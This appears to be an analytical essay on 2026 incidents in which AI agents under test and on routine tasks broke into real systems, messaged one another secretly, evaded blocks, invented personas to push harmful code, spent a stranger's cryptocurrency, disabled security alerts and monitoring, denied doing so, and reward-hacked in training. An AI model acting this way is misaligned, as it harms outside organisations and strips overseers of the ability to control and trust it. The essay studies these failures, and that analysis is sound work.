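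Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent did refuse to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, arguing that this would manipulate a person. The agent that had proposed the email dropped the idea. But no agent tried to alert a human, and Wijk and colleagues found at most six that considered it.

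### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, agents in training were already leaving one another notes in the package store. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the store, and the resulting investigation found that agents had given themselves administrator privileges. The leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise interprets OpenAI's report as showing that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

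After the July outage, OpenAI took the package store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day agents found another way to exchange messages, and on 9 July one reached the internet. This is close to the situation Brooks imagined with his uppity robots. The builders met the behaviour early, as Shah also predicted, and added controls within two days. They fixed the particular flaws, but the agents still tended to look for new ones.

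That tendency seems to have come from training. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild some software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the scoring program rewarded it. Another agent had to give a post a particular time on a practice website that had no way to do this. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating and probing became more common over training runs that went into the research model.

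OpenAI's loopholes were mistakes in a company's ordinary training, and nobody had pointed them out to the model, unlike the loopholes in the laboratory studies of reward hacking. This removes one objection to those studies. However, OpenAI found the connection between the loopholes and the attack by reviewing its own records afterward, and it has not shown by experiment that different training would have prevented the attack.

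OpenAI called the attack "an outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The combination may have been rare, but its parts were not surprising, because OpenAI had trained its models for persistence, the ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible, and agents had been leaving messages since May. OpenAI's later tests give it a better argument. In the company's own preliminary measurements, the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could cut the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold.

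The outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 full transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarize them. That model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they might not have noticed if it had misled them. They also had no access to the research model, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

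### Two tests with an open connection

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents had been assigned to break into a simulated computer network. AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations.

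In the worst incident, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would not have chosen.

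AISI had made mistakes. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not reconsidered this as models became more capable. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But agents also took unauthorized actions in runs where they had what they needed to succeed honestly, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

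Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed further cases on the day of AISI's announcement. Anthropic had already disclosed its own. After reading about Hugging Face, the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

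Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a game in which models had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Three models then behaved in different ways.

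- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it broke into the real company instead, and in one or more of them it reached several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognized each time that the system was real, and carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Early on it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
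- An unreleased research model searched about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. When it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. This fairly describes most of what happened, because the models had orders to attack and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that a system was real. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but it more or less concedes that one run of one model on one task is too little to establish a trend.

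### Cases outside security tests

The July incidents all began with an order to break into something, so a defender of the argument could reasonably say that they are weak evidence of how agents behave on harmless tasks. Cases that OpenAI disclosed in October are more relevant. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, describes four from June.

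In one incident, an agent assigned to look up public information entered an organization's internal system, made changes, and kept its access after somebody reversed them. It downloaded 147,451 rows of private tables and did not mention this to the people who had set the task. In another, an internal model was looking for figures on hospital beds on a government website. When the site blocked its request, it kept trying until it found a way around the controls, and took 24 years of data. Its written reasoning contained several questions about whether this was ethical. An AI grader marked some of the resulting answers right and some wrong, but did not reliably flag how the model had obtained them.

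A third agent needed money to complete a coding task. It found a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the owner had probably abandoned it, and spent from it. Kovacs (2026) points out in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that the funds were test currency. The agent left the payment out of its report.

Two more cases occurred during routine programming in October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team while repairing software. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and it took this to cover the alerts. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match an example. When asked, it denied doing this. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

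Neither agent had an impossible task or an order to attack anyone. Both may simply have misread their instructions. The consequences were small, but when an agent disables an alarm by mistake, later errors become harder to notice.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorized. This is the best recent evidence for Brooks's view that builders will catch bad traits and refuse to live with them, since OpenAI gave up a product launch. It also means that the trait had persisted through at least two months of work by a company with strong reason to remove it.

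On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it tested its models without adequate safeguards. The state counts more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The complaint mentions intrusions into Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, according to Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem the whole industry shares. No court has ruled on the allegations.

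### Whether these were accidents

Critics of the effort argument can say that AI agents have already taken unintended autonomous action. One agent attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI asking it to, and another invented a crowd of supporters for harmful code, which nobody at AISI had requested. The agents chose these steps over hours or days, without a person approving each one.

Defenders of the argument have three answers, each partly right. The first is that large teams built these agents, at great expense, to act autonomously. This is true, so in none of the incidents did a system become an agent when nobody wanted one. But training an agent to persist and cooperate doesn't mean wanting it to recruit hundreds of others for a burglary.

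The second answer is that people had set up the tests badly. How much this excuses depends on the case. Anthropic's models used access that somebody had left open, after being told that they had none. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but not for the purposes they used it for. OpenAI's agents had no such permission and broke through the barriers. But human error is part of most accidents. An engineer who says that nobody will build a dangerous machine by accident is assuming that people won't make this kind of mistake, and three of the most careful testing organizations in the world made it within a few months.

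The last answer is that no independent mind arose by itself, which is correct on the evidence so far. Anthropic saw no sign of a model with a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents deceived people to finish their assigned task. Someone can therefore still use the no-accident conclusion to deny that a machine will develop its own ambitions. But the conclusion also covers unwanted autonomous behaviour, and the incidents contradict that part of it.

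These incidents are weaker evidence of how far off more capable machines are. Agents that coordinate for days without supervision are autonomous to more than a trivial degree, so autonomy in that limited sense has already arrived. Yet the same agents also behaved very foolishly. They spent days trying to outwit a scorer that did not exist, and one of them gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before it went ahead. A sceptic who thinks that general intelligence is decades away could find support throughout the transcripts.

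### Rates, missing cases and goals

These disclosures don't show how often AI agents take unauthorized actions in ordinary use. Ten of AISI's 122 runs, about 8%, included one. The runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used, so we can't rely on the range of about 4% to 15% that independent runs would give for the true rate under the same conditions. The rate also varied widely by model. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unauthorized action, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with other models.

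Anthropic's rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is about 1,900 times lower than AISI's rate, even though both sets of runs included Mythos 5. Most of the gap must come from the conditions. AISI gave its agents open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could conceivably have got online. Neither organization measured how often agents take unintended actions when customers give them everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or tidying a spreadsheet. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of such tasks, all equally closely.

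The list of cases is also incomplete, and nobody knows by how much. OpenAI discovered three of its four June incidents only in August or September. Its public page had 19 entries by October, while California alleges more than 80 incidents and says most of the intrusions had never become public. The two counts may define an incident differently. Companies that search their records more thoroughly will find more incidents, so their agents will seem worse behaved than those of companies that never look. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own.

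It is harder still to tell whether any of these models has lasting goals. Each agent worked on one task for a few days at most and then stopped. Its written reasoning is useful evidence, but it may leave out or misstate what drove the behaviour. AISI cannot say with confidence when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The help that OpenAI's agents gave one another is the hardest behaviour to explain as mere obedience to a task. An agent that ruined its own test to gather information for strangers was neither following its instructions nor improving its own score. Some agents wrote that they were being altruistic or serving "the collective". OpenAI thinks the habit spread from training in which agents earned rewards for working together through an approved tool. If this plausible explanation is right, the agents picked up a more general disposition than their developers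 intended. That still would not show that the model wants anything between tasks. Researchers could test for that by giving the same model many unrelated tasks and checking whether it keeps pursuing the same end, even when doing so reduces its reward.

The Decoder reports that METR has asked for investigations of the training runs to find out what rewarded the behaviour. In November OpenAI announced a pilot scheme that will give METR, Apollo Research and two other organizations access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and periods of training that OpenAI has agreed to in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.
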